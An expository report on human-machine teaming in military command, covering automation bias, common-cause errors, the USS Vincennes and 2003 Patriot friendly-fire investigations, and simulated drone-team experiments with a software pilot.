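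By the time the USS Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing in April 1987, after about a million settings, no recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft. Veterans estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors of this kind in twenty years. These figures don't show how much the checking helped, because the Navy did not document errors that someone corrected in time. The listeners may have caught thousands of mistakes or very few.

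A reviewer can catch many of a machine's errors but may miss more when rushed. Suppose a machine labels 1,000 items and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 50 errors. If a reviewer checks every label and misses 10% of the errors, 5 remain. If the reviewer is in a hurry and misses half, 25 remain.

Now suppose the reviewer is careful again, but 2% of the records in a database that both the machine and the reviewer use are wrong. The machine relies on these records and mislabels the 20 items they describe. The reviewer looks up the same records, finds that they match the labels, and approves all 20. Together with the 5 ordinary errors the reviewer misses, about 25 errors get through, as many as with the hurried reviewer.

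| Situation | Machine's own errors that pass | Wrong records that pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Hurried reviewer | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Careful reviewer, faulty database | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Two careful reviewers, faulty database | fewer than 1 | 20 | about 20 |
| Hurried reviewer, faulty database | 25 | 20 | about 45 |

A fault that misleads the human and the machine together is a common-cause error. Extra time, better training and a second reviewer reduce the machine's own errors, but none of them helps catch the 20 wrong records if everyone looks them up in the same place. Cross-checking works only to the extent that the checker's errors are independent of the errors being checked.

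A second database helps if someone compiled it separately. If it also has 2% of its records wrong, at random, both will be wrong about the same item less than once in 1,000. But they will disagree about 39 of every 1,000 items, and an officer who spent two minutes resolving each disagreement would need 78 minutes. A database copied from the first would contain the same errors, so comparing the two would not reveal them. Carrier crews guarded against shared errors by having separate teams set the engines. Only a wrong instruction from the control tower could mislead all the teams, and the ship had further independent checks in the tower.

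The example overstates the reviewer's reliability in two ways. The reviewer in it never changes a correct label, but one who wrongly changed 1% of the 950 correct labels would add nine or ten errors, more than the careful reviewer misses. The example also treats the machine's errors as no harder to spot than any others, but a faint radar echo that the software mislabels may well confuse the officer too. Automation bias, which later laboratory experiments measured, increases the share of errors that people miss even when they are not rushed.

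Bainbridge doubted that a person could check a fast computer's decisions. A computer can weigh more factors than the operator, and do it faster, so the operator can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, the operator has no sound basis for judging the result either. She concluded that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a pace that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. For a command staff, that means giving up some of the speed they bought the software for.

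### Sending a question to whoever knows

Military staffs rely on distributed expertise, meaning that the knowledge needed for good decisions is spread across the team and must reach whoever decides. This requires someone to notice a question, know who can answer it and reach that person in time. The decision-maker must then take the answer seriously, whatever the rank of the person who gave it.

When Rochlin and colleagues went aboard a US aircraft carrier, they found that flight operations ran almost as if everyone were equal, despite the ship's steep hierarchy and strict discipline. They had expected a constant series of formal orders. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the duty to stop flying immediately on seeing a danger, without asking anyone. Superiors might question the sailor's judgement later, but they would not punish a mistake, and they often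 praised a correct call in public.

La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, describe the same people moving between three ways of working. In quiet periods, people make decisions according to rank. When the tempo rises, skill matters more than rank, and a junior specialist can direct a superior. In an emergency, everyone follows a rehearsed script. Roberts, Stout and Halpern (1994), in *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, also found that people at the lowest levels of two carriers could make important decisions, and that the crews often changed how they made decisions.

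Rank still mattered, and Rochlin and colleagues call it the lubricant of the informal arrangements. They also saw officers from different units settle the next day's flying by arguing in person and by telephone. The officers asked a superior for an order only when they deadlocked, which was rare. One likely reason is that an officer with a secure place in the hierarchy can defer to a junior without losing standing.

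Sharing work and expertise requires people to know who knows what, and on a carrier hardly any of that knowledge is written down. The crew learn it by working together, but almost all of them leave within about forty months. Long-serving chief petty officers, who move between similar ships, pass much of it from one crew to the next, and constant training passes on the rest. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers judged the risks to be visibly higher.

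The researchers also mention ZOG, a computer system on the USS Carl Vinson that was an early attempt to put the ship's knowledge into software. Someone would have had to enter almost complete information about how the ship operated. The researchers considered this close to impossible, since probably no one in the Navy knew all the tasks and how they fitted together. A modern program could learn a good deal from a staff's messages without manual entry, but it would still miss whatever people know and never write down, and so could send questions to the wrong officer.

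The carrier studies are good evidence that a military hierarchy can let expertise override rank at high tempo, but weaker evidence that this made the ships safe. The researchers watched organisations that were succeeding and acknowledged that they had done little to compare them with others. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that they studied only parts of larger organisations, and that flight operations are just one of a carrier's complex tasks. The 1987 article warns that preparing for combat damage requires a different kind of backup from preventing accidents.

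Everyone, including the sailor, could halt flying, but that authority didn't extend to ordering a launch. In peacetime, a needless halt usually does little harm. An air-defence crew has no equally safe choice, because holding fire could spare an airliner or let a bomber through. Giving every member, or every program, the right to stop the crew from firing would prevent some disasters and cause others.

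### What a machine has to offer

Software that joins a team has to supply at least some of what people who work together need from one another. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) begins with the Basic Compact, a mostly unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals, repair misunderstandings and warn the others before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital turns on the emergency lights to warn other drivers not to expect normal behaviour. Team members must also be able to predict and redirect one another, and must maintain their common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share.

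Johnson and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2004 article, reduce this to three requirements that an engineer can design for: observability, predictability and directability. Software is observable if its teammates can see what it is doing and how well it is handling the task. It is predictable if they can anticipate its actions well enough to plan around them, and directable if they can change what it does while it is working.

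Observability is hard to achieve. Like the uncrewed boat whose extra engine power hides a fouled propeller, an autopilot can mask ice on one wing until it reaches the limit of what it can correct. According to Klein and colleagues, alarms with rigid thresholds, the obvious remedy, in practice sound either too early, and therefore too often, or too late. People need to be observable as well. During an Army exercise, a brigade commander saw an important event appear on the shared display and telephoned a staff officer, because the system gave him no way to tell whether the officer had noticed it.

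One of the main attractions of autonomy is that a program can adapt to circumstances or to its user, but the more it adapts, the less predictable it becomes. Directability partly remedies this. Engineers can write policies, explicit limits on the software's behaviour that people can change while it runs. A crew might forbid its software to label anything hostile inside an airline corridor, then lift the ban when civil flights stop. The crew still couldn't predict every label, but they would know that the software wouldn't label anything in the corridor hostile while the ban was in force.

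The four mechanisms need these qualities to different degrees. A fixed division of tasks can work with software that is only predictable. To move work from one member to another, somebody has to see that a member is in trouble and be able to reassign the task. A reviewer needs to see what a label is based on, because otherwise nobody can tell that the software and the reviewer are relying on the same faulty record.

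Signals also take time to send and to read, so Klein and colleagues make every team member responsible for limiting the time and effort that coordination takes. A crew with four minutes to identify an aircraft doesn't have time for software to explain its every step.

"Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity" (2004) described no automation, existing or in prospect, that could enter fully into the Basic Compact, and it compared the teammates then imaginable to a young child or a novice. That judgement is now dated, since current language models can ask what an order means, explain a plan and report a problem in ordinary words. But a fluent report is useful to the crew only if it is true, and a program that misreports its own condition is less observable than one with a crude warning light.

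### Three designs

Designers have proposed several ways of building these qualities into a team. One of the oldest is to fix in advance how much of each function the machine performs, using a scale of levels of automation such as Sheridan and Verplank's. O'Neill and colleagues divide that scale into no autonomy (levels 1 to 4), partial autonomy (5 and 6) and high autonomy (7 to 10), a version that Gao and colleagues reproduce. At level 6, for instance, a person has a limited time to veto an action before the machine carries it out.

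Shneiderman, who criticises the word "teammate", also objects to using a single scale on which more automation must mean less human control. He would measure the two separately, so that a design can score high on both. For example, air-defence software could label every track by itself and still let an officer inspect any label, pause the process or change the rules immediately.

In a mixed-initiative design, no one divides the work between the person and the machine beforehand. Either can act first, and whichever is better placed to do a task takes it on. Work therefore shifts between them by design, which also makes it difficult to know who is doing which task.

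Coactive design starts from how team members depend on each other. Johnson and colleagues first ask what knowledge, skill, energy or time each member lacks to do a job alone. Some of the resulting dependencies are "hard", meaning the job can't be done without help, and others are "soft", meaning help would improve the result. Meeting one need often creates another. For example, a blind person needs a guide dog to get around obstacles, and the dog then needs the person to tell it where to go. The designer follows these chains of needs and, at every link, gives each member ways to observe, predict and direct the other.

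Suppose the crew's radar picks up an aircraft that matches no flight plan. With a fixed level of automation, the software suggests the label "unknown" and the officer confirms or changes it, as with every other track. With mixed initiative, the software might detect that the officer has six tracks waiting and clear the routine ones itself, so the officer can deal with this one. In a coactive design, the software would show that it had compared the track only with flights scheduled for that route. The officer, who has heard that a storm is pushing airliners north, could then tell it to search the diverted flights too.

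Coactive design looks like the best teamwork, but it requires the most communication. Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker (2023), in *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats*, compare the three designs for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. They expected levels of automation to work best where there is little to keep track of and conditions change little, because planners can then assign the tasks beforehand. They expected coactive design to do better in complex, fast-changing situations, which demand constant feedback, but suspected that it might be too reactive, at least at first, for time-critical tasks.

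They illustrated their reasoning with a fighter that works with drones to attack an air-defence network, and rated each design using workshops with military officers. More radars and launchers made the situation more complex.

| Design | Few enemy elements | Many enemy elements |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of automation | High coordination, medium cost | High coordination, high cost |
| Mixed initiative | Very high coordination, high cost | High coordination, high cost |
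| Coactive design | Medium coordination, high cost | Medium coordination, medium cost |

Stensrud and colleagues consider these ratings largely consistent with their theory. The cost ratings are consistent with it, since the relative cost of coactive design falls as complexity rises. The coordination ratings fit poorly, because coactive design is rated lowest even against many enemy elements, where it should be preferable according to the theory. The ratings are preliminary and come from discussion, so they can't settle which design works best, but they give reason to doubt that closer teamwork is always the right response to complexity, especially when time is short.

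The Norwegian researchers suggest combining the designs. Crews could use prepared "plays", like a sports team's, for situations they can foresee, and work more closely with the software when a situation doesn't fit a play. This resembles the carriers, where people follow scripts in emergencies but argue over the next day's flying. The approach also requires someone to recognise, under pressure, that a play no longer fits.

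### The ironies of automation

All of these designs rely on a person to step in when the software gets something badly wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice and knowledge people need to do so. She found it ironic that designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate the work, then depend on the same operator to rescue the system in situations they failed to foresee.

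Operators who only monitor an automatic system first lose their skill at controlling the process by hand. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator is becoming a novice again, and will have to take over when something is already wrong and the job is harder than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge noted a worry that the first automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

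Awareness of the present situation is a separate problem. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An officer who has left identification to the software and suddenly has to take over may have four minutes in total. Watching more closely doesn't solve this, because vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't help much either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

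Bainbridge recommended that machines fail obviously, without masking a growing fault. Operators should control the process by hand for part of each shift or, where that is impractical, practise on simulators. Training should teach general strategies as well as set responses, since simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Where a system can fail within seconds, a person can't serve as a backup, so the response has to be automatic. She thought designers should not build the system if they can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Perrow reached a similar conclusion about some systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

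Later designers have replied that the fault lies in the division of labour she described, in which the machine works and the person watches. One proposal is to change the level of automation as circumstances demand, so that the person regularly does some of the work. Johnson and Bradshaw, as summarised by Stensrud and colleagues, blame the loss of awareness on systems that are opaque to their users. If the software supports interdependence, so that the person can see what it is doing and has reason to respond, the person should stay aware.

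This is a good reply on awareness but a weaker one on skill. An officer who told the software about the storm two minutes ago knows more about the track than one who has only watched labels appear. But an officer can work closely with a program for years without ever identifying a difficult track alone. Bainbridge also foresaw that a very good display might leave operators knowing less about the process, because people remember better what they have had to think about.

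*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields in which technology plays a critical role, found that the ironies remained even though machines had become faster and more reliable. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, suggest that the usual remedies, including training, procedures and better design, can also enlarge the problems they are supposed to solve.

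Better software may make this problem worse, because crews stay in practice by correcting the program's mistakes, and a program that is nearly always right gives them few to correct. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might therefore need the greatest investment in operator training. An armed force that buys such software partly to save on people would have to spend some of the savings on having its officers practise identifying tracks with the software switched off.

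## Accident investigations: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three aircrew. In each case the crew had software that tracked aircraft and very little time to identify them. The mistakes were nearly opposite, so comparing the cases is more useful than studying them separately.

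### Seven minutes in the Persian Gulf

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis also recorded, second by second, what its sensors detected and which buttons the operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), could therefore compare the crew's memories with these recordings.

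On the morning of 3 July the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. Times in the table are in minutes from the first radar detection, ranges are in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each), and altitudes come from the tapes.

| Minutes | Range | Altitude (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
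| 0 | 47 | 900 | Aegis assigns track number 4474, and an operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 1 | 44 | 2,500 | Aegis replaces the number with 4131, which another ship is using |
| 2 | 40 | 4,000 | The crew broadcast a first warning |
| 3 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military code, and the crew tag the aircraft as an F-14 fighter |
| 4 | 29 | 7,000 | The crew tell headquarters they will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
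| 5 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 6 | 16 | 11,230 | Late in this minute, an operator starts reporting a descent |
| 7 | 12 | 12,370 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 7¾ | 8 | 13,500 | Two missiles hit the airliner |

The airliner climbed the whole way and never left its air corridor. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible threat for about four of the seven minutes. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region and reviewed Fogarty's findings, estimated the time for the decision itself at less than a minute.

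Several circumstances had made that decision more likely before the airliner took off. Ships had local instructions to label every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake in 1987, the rules of engagement were revised to stress that captains need not wait to be shot at. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence officers had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The crew's identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes behind schedule.

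### A code from the wrong aircraft

Flight 655 automatically answered radio queries with a civilian code throughout. But about three minutes after detection, the identification supervisor saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

Fogarty traced the mistake to how the query equipment worked. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the equipment kept monitoring the area around the airfield until somebody reset it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal to the ship from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas.

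Aegis never attached the military code to the airliner's track. The supervisor still announced an F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another operator typed "F-14" as a label on the large screens. The shared display now showed a human guess beside the radar's measurements, and the guess looked just as authoritative. Fogarty did not blame a fault in Aegis, but he recommended finding a way to make the query equipment follow the selected aircraft.

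### Three explanations for a descent that never happened

The captain and his senior officers faced four large screens, each about a metre square. These showed an aircraft's position, course, speed and label, but could not show its altitude in real time. An officer who wanted the altitude had to select the track and read a small text panel at his own console, or rely on what others called out.

The altitudes that Rogers heard were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who helped keep the air picture up to date, began reporting that it was descending, 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. He repeated this at every pause in the conversation, and three other operators supported him.

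Fogarty could not reconcile these reports with the tapes, so he asked Navy medical specialists for help. Drawing on their advice, he suggested "scenario fulfillment," meaning that the coordinator was convinced an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously made the data fit. Fogarty also allowed for a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have called out ranges that others took for altitudes, or confused the two on his own panel. The coordinator's memory fits this explanation rather well, since he recalled the aircraft at 10,000 feet and 10 miles when the missiles were launched, whereas the tapes put it at 12,950 feet. "Eleven, ten, nine" could be either the range in miles of an approaching aircraft or the altitude in thousands of feet of a diving one.

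A third explanation, from Rogers himself, is that the crew confused two aircraft. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis that draws on interviews with him, argues for this account. Aegis had first numbered the airliner 4474, while the frigate USS Sides reported it over a data link as 4131. Aegis correctly matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and freed 4474 without alerting anyone. Another American ship then happened to give 4474 to an A-6 attack aircraft over 100 miles away, and a British ship passed that track on to the Vincennes. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Someone typed in the number and read out the A-6's data, which showed it descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

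The tapes support part of this account. One console called up 4474 for five seconds at about that time, and its panel would have shown 11,900 feet and 448 knots. After the shooting, the Vincennes's crew reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, much closer to the A-6's speed than to the 385 knots the airliner reached. But the same panel would also have shown that the aircraft was 110 miles away. Aegis also dropped 4474 about forty seconds later, before the captain began to receive the false altitudes, although several operators remembered an earlier descent.

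Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft carried the number 4131 at once. That doesn't exclude Rogers's version, which depends on somebody using the old number, but Fogarty didn't blame the old number either. The evidence that Rogers asked about 4474 is his own account, and he had an obvious interest in an explanation other than a panicking crew. According to Nancy Roberts's *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (1992), the ship did not record its internal voice circuits, so nobody can check what he asked. Roberts (not the Karlene Roberts of the carrier studies) supervised Dotterway's thesis, and even she doubts that anyone will ever know which explanation is right.

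If Rogers's account is correct, the software worked as intended but still misled its users, because they had no way to see that it had changed the number. That would be a failure of observability in Johnson and colleagues' sense.

### Why no correction prevailed

About four minutes after detection, an officer aboard the Vincennes who saw the track slowly climbing jumped up and told Captain Rogers that it was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the crew kept the mistaken F-14 label. The chronology records the officer's warning once, whereas the coordinator repeated his own until he was shouting.

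A change Rogers made for the Gulf also removed a check. He had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him to manage the air picture for the whole force, and filled the post of ship's air-defence coordinator with an officer who had learned the job only by doing it. The tapes show the coordinator pressing the wrong sequence of buttons while another operator, who needed his authorisation, sent the same request more than 20 times. The tactical information coordinator thought him a weak leader and took the lead himself. Authority thus passed to someone who was very sure of himself but wrong, whereas aboard the aircraft carriers that Rochlin and colleagues studied, it passed in busy periods to those with the most skill.

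The experienced officer beside Rogers was the last person who could have caught the error. The panel in front of him showed the correct altitude, but without looking at it he told Rogers that the aircraft was diving towards the ship. He explained to investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He accepted his colleagues' word instead of the machine's output, which is the reverse of automation bias.

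The operators agreed with one another, but some may have been repeating what they had heard from others. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that it was not clear they had reached their conclusion independently. Another man, whose console had no altitude display, reported hearing of a drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet. A shared voice circuit can produce a common-cause error, just as a shared database can.

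The crew of the Sides, 18 miles to the east, were tracking the same airliner. Their captain saw it at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, partly because it would pass well clear of his ship and was not emitting a fighter's radar signals. Two of his crew thought it was an airliner carrying pilgrims and remembered telling a superior, who did not remember hearing it. The investigators' chronology shows no message passing either judgement to the Vincennes. The task force commander, who approved the engagement, had no live data to check the Vincennes' reports against.

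Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably had not decided the outcome, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack, and one without the F-14 label would still have been "assumed hostile". If Crowe was right, catching the altitude error through better teamwork would probably not have saved the airliner, and the rules for labelling unknown aircraft mattered more. Fogarty himself thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone.

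The Pentagon cleared the captain and crew but faulted one officer for not verifying the information he passed to Rogers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The defence secretary ordered an administrative censure withdrawn. Fogarty and Crowe recommended looking at ways to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe suggested a simple indication of "ascending" or "descending".

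### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

Fogarty also recommended that the Navy study how stress affects the crews of highly computerised warships. Nancy Roberts describes how his suggestion about stress came to be treated as fact. In October 1988 five psychologists told Congress that failures of judgement under intense stress had clearly contributed to the shooting. They based this on Fogarty's report and his superiors' comments. Congress then authorised a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS, and its researchers cited the Vincennes as an example of what stress can do.

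The Navy's medical team may have been less sure than Fogarty's summary of the specialists' advice suggests. Rogers's memoir, as Roberts quotes it, contains a passage from the team's draft report that calls it "highly implausible" for five or more operators to have suffered the same distortion. However, Rogers was the ship's captain, so his memoir is not a neutral source.

The programme examined equipment as well as stress. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, first tested experienced officers in busy peacekeeping scenarios close to shore, and found that the equipment of the time served them poorly. They then built prototype displays around two ways officers think: recognising a familiar pattern, and putting together an explanation when the evidence conflicts. A display of the second kind would have suited the Vincennes,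 whose officers had to make sense of a civilian code, a military code and a silent aircraft. The baseline tests do not show whether the new displays worked.

In other experiments, teams of five played a naval officer and his staff in a simulated command centre, with ambiguous information spread among them. Training in how to coordinate significantly improved their results, most of all under high stress. It also changed how they communicated, with members anticipating what the others would need. Training can therefore help teams under stress, whether or not stress caused the error on the Vincennes. But all the team members were people, so the experiments don't show whether software could learn to anticipate in the same way.

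### Patriot in Iraq

In 2003 the Patriot batteries were in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. They were not assigned to shoot down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. They shot down two friendly jets. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that one had been mistaken for an anti-radiation missile and the other for a ballistic missile. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response, without killing anyone.

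The board described the batteries' operating protocol as "largely automatic" and found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But in 30 days in Iraq, Patriot crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

A hypothetical error rate shows why that ratio matters. Suppose the software recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly sortie in 5,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, it would produce about eight false missile labels alongside nine true ones, so nearly half of all missile labels would belong to friendly aircraft. If the enemy had fired 500 missiles, fewer than 2% of the missile labels would have been wrong. Operators who trust the labels the right amount during a barrage can therefore trust them too much when few missiles are being fired, even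 if the software hasn't changed.

A false missile label also leaves a crew less time to question it. A missile may fly several times as fast as an aircraft, so a crew that accepts the label will think it has much less time to act than it does. The board's full report is secret, and its public summary gives no timings for either shooting.

Operators who did question a label had little to check it against. The encrypted radio query that should have identified friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships could not reliably share and match their tracks. Even a battery's closest link, to its own battalion headquarters, was sometimes weak. Operators may have deferred to the software less through their own failing than because their training and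 equipment left them no alternative.

The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no enemy missile caused damage or deaths. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. That suits airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, but the board also expected future wars to bring missile and air attacks at the same time. In those conditions, operators may be too slow to act as a backup, as Bainbridge warned. A battery would need to change how it operated as the threat changed, and someone would have to recognise when to make the change.

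### Opposite errors

The Vincennes crew acted on a false account of an aircraft although their panels displayed largely correct data, whereas the Patriot crews in Iraq accepted a false classification. Telling operators to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner, but the Patriot operators had already learned to trust theirs. Telling them to rely on their own judgement would have helped only if they had something to base it on.

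Human and machine error are hard to separate in these cases. The error on the Vincennes began with query equipment that was easy to misuse, and people had chosen both the Patriot's automatic protocol and the training that went with it. The board acknowledged that the incidents involved complex chains of failures and that it often lacked the data to identify exact causes. It is reasonable to infer that trust in the software contributed to the Patriot shootings, but the public findings do not establish what either crew was thinking.

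Neither case involved software with its own role in the team, and some of the needed repairs were improvements to tools. On the Vincennes, an arrow on the large screen showing that the airliner was climbing might have helped as much as any artificial teammate. A program could have gone further by interrupting on the voice circuit to contradict the coordinator, but when an officer spoke up, the only response was a raised hand. A crew would have to listen to software more readily than the Vincennes's crew listened to that officer, without trusting it too much, as happened with the Patriot batteries.

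### Limits of accident evidence

Investigators study the cases that went wrong, so the Vincennes inquiry can't show how often crews with the same equipment correctly identified the more than 1,000 commercial flights that flew over the Persian Gulf each week in 1988. The Patriot figures at least allow a comparison of two lost jets with 41,000 sorties. But they don't include how many aircraft the system misidentified and operators caught in time, which would best measure what people added to the system.

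Hindsight also makes Flight 655's civilian code and its place in an air corridor seem like decisive evidence that it was an airliner. At the time they were weak evidence, because a military aircraft can send a civilian code and air corridors covered more than half the Gulf. Rogers even found the flight's position suspicious, since it was three or four miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide corridor and he was used to airliners that kept to the middle. The Stark's crew had suffered from the opposite mistake a year earlier. An inquiry into a ship that fired too late gives captains reasons to fire sooner, and they may then fire too soon.

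Fogarty, who was investigating his own service, delivered his report 25 days after the shooting. Nancy Roberts points out that the first official accounts placed the airliner outside its corridor and the Vincennes in international waters, defending a merchant ship. In fact, the cruiser was in Iranian waters and there was no merchant ship. She also cites press reports that the investigators never interviewed several important witnesses. She proposes mixing disciplines on the investigating team, because psychologists tend to find psychological causes and sociologists structural ones.

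A longer investigation by a better team would not have settled the disagreement between Crist and Crowe. They had the same tapes and testimony but differed over what Rogers would have done if someone had told him the aircraft was climbing. Researchers could test this only in a simulator, by running the same seven minutes many times with different crews and giving some of them the correct altitude.

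## Laboratory experiments in which software fills a seat on the team

A laboratory in Mesa, Arizona, has run such experiments since 1997 with teams that fly a simulated reconnaissance drone. In the most useful ones, the researchers varied only the pilot, who was a novice, an expert or a computer program.

### Three people and one drone

The team uses a drone to photograph targets on the ground, and each member has only part of what is needed to do this. A navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each waypoint. A pilot flies the drone. A photographer sets the camera, and can get a usable picture only if the drone is at a suitable altitude and speed. For every target, the navigator sends the pilot the limits, the pilot and the photographer agree on an altitude and speed, and the photographer reports whether the picture was good, which the others need to know before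 moving on.

The task involves distributed expertise on a small scale, so it can stand in for C2 work. It is also fairly time-compressed. A mission has 11 or 12 targets and lasts at most 40 minutes, which leaves about three and a half minutes for each target, close to the four minutes an air-defence crew might have to identify an aircraft. The task isn't hypercomplex, though, because one person who could see all three sets of screens could follow everything.

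Team members communicate by typed chat. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016), the final report of a project funded by the US Office of Naval Research, gives two reasons: the software to be tested handled text better than speech, and command centres were increasingly using chat. The project first compared chat with voice in 20 all-human teams. Recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a typed message, and teams with shorter delays did better. The voice teams scored higher in every mission, but not by enough to rule out chance.

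### A program in the pilot's seat

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the program and called it the synthetic teammate. It was a cognitive model, so it imitated steps in human thinking, such as retrieving a memory, rather than learning its job from a large body of data. It had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It had to read its teammates' messages, write its own, keep track of the situation and fly the drone. In 120 test runs with simple software agents in the other two seats, it averaged 889 out of 1,000 points for its work as pilot, more than the novice humans later scored.

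The researchers then gave the program two human teammates. They ran 30 teams: ten had the program as pilot, ten had a novice human pilot, and ten had an experimenter who knew the task well and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment. Each team flew five missions. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) presents the main results, and the 2016 report gives the figures.

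| Average | Software pilot | Novice human pilot | Expert human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target-processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The mission score starts at 1,000 and falls with missed targets, a low rate of good photographs and time spent with a warning or alarm showing. The teams with the software scored 44 points higher than the all-novice teams. This difference was not statistically significant, but with only ten teams of each kind, the experiment could have missed a real difference in either direction. The teams with an expert pilot scored clearly higher than both.

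Target-processing efficiency is a narrower measure. A team loses one point for every second the drone spends within range of a target and 200 points if it misses the picture. The software teams scored 46 points lower than the novices, a statistically significant difference. This is equivalent to 46 extra seconds at each target, one more missed picture for every four or five targets, or a mixture of the two. Forty-six seconds is a large share of the task's three and a half minutes per target.

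The most instructive result may be the software pilot's own score, which averaged 889 when its teammates were other programs and 608 when they were people. A military buyer who had seen only the 120 test runs would have expected an above-average pilot. Cooke and colleagues had predicted that the program would do better independently than as a team player. Its scores also varied about three times as much as the novice pilots' and fell between the first mission and the fourth, while the novices' rose.

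In four of the fifty missions with the software, it stopped interacting with its teammates altogether, even when they sent it well-formed messages on time. The researchers treated those missions' scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. That is a reasonable way to study how a working program affects a team, but it leaves out the program's worst failures. If the estimates were close to the average, scoring the four missions as zero would reduce the software teams' mission score to about 270, still no worse than the novices'. But a real headquarters can't replace a failed mission with an estimate, so a pilot that stopped responding in about one mission in twelve would be a serious concern.

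### Information nobody asked for

Lyons and colleagues note in their review that human teams generally do better when members offer information without being asked ("pushing") than when they wait for requests ("pulling"). Pushing saves a message and, in the drone task, the ten seconds or so before a question is read, but it requires anticipating what a teammate will need.

The program was poor at this. It could request information and answer questions, but it had little information about its teammates' jobs, and its teams sent the fewest status updates. All-human teams asked fewer questions about each other's status as they gained experience, with novice teams going from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the fifth. The software teams' count barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.8. Cooke and colleagues describe the software teams as pulling information more than they pushed it, but by these counts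 they also asked fewer questions than the novice teams in both the first and last missions. It may be more accurate to say that they exchanged fewer questions and updates alike, and that their way of working did not develop with experience. Their messages fell into a rigid, predictable pattern, while the novice teams' messages were erratic and the best teams' were somewhere in between.

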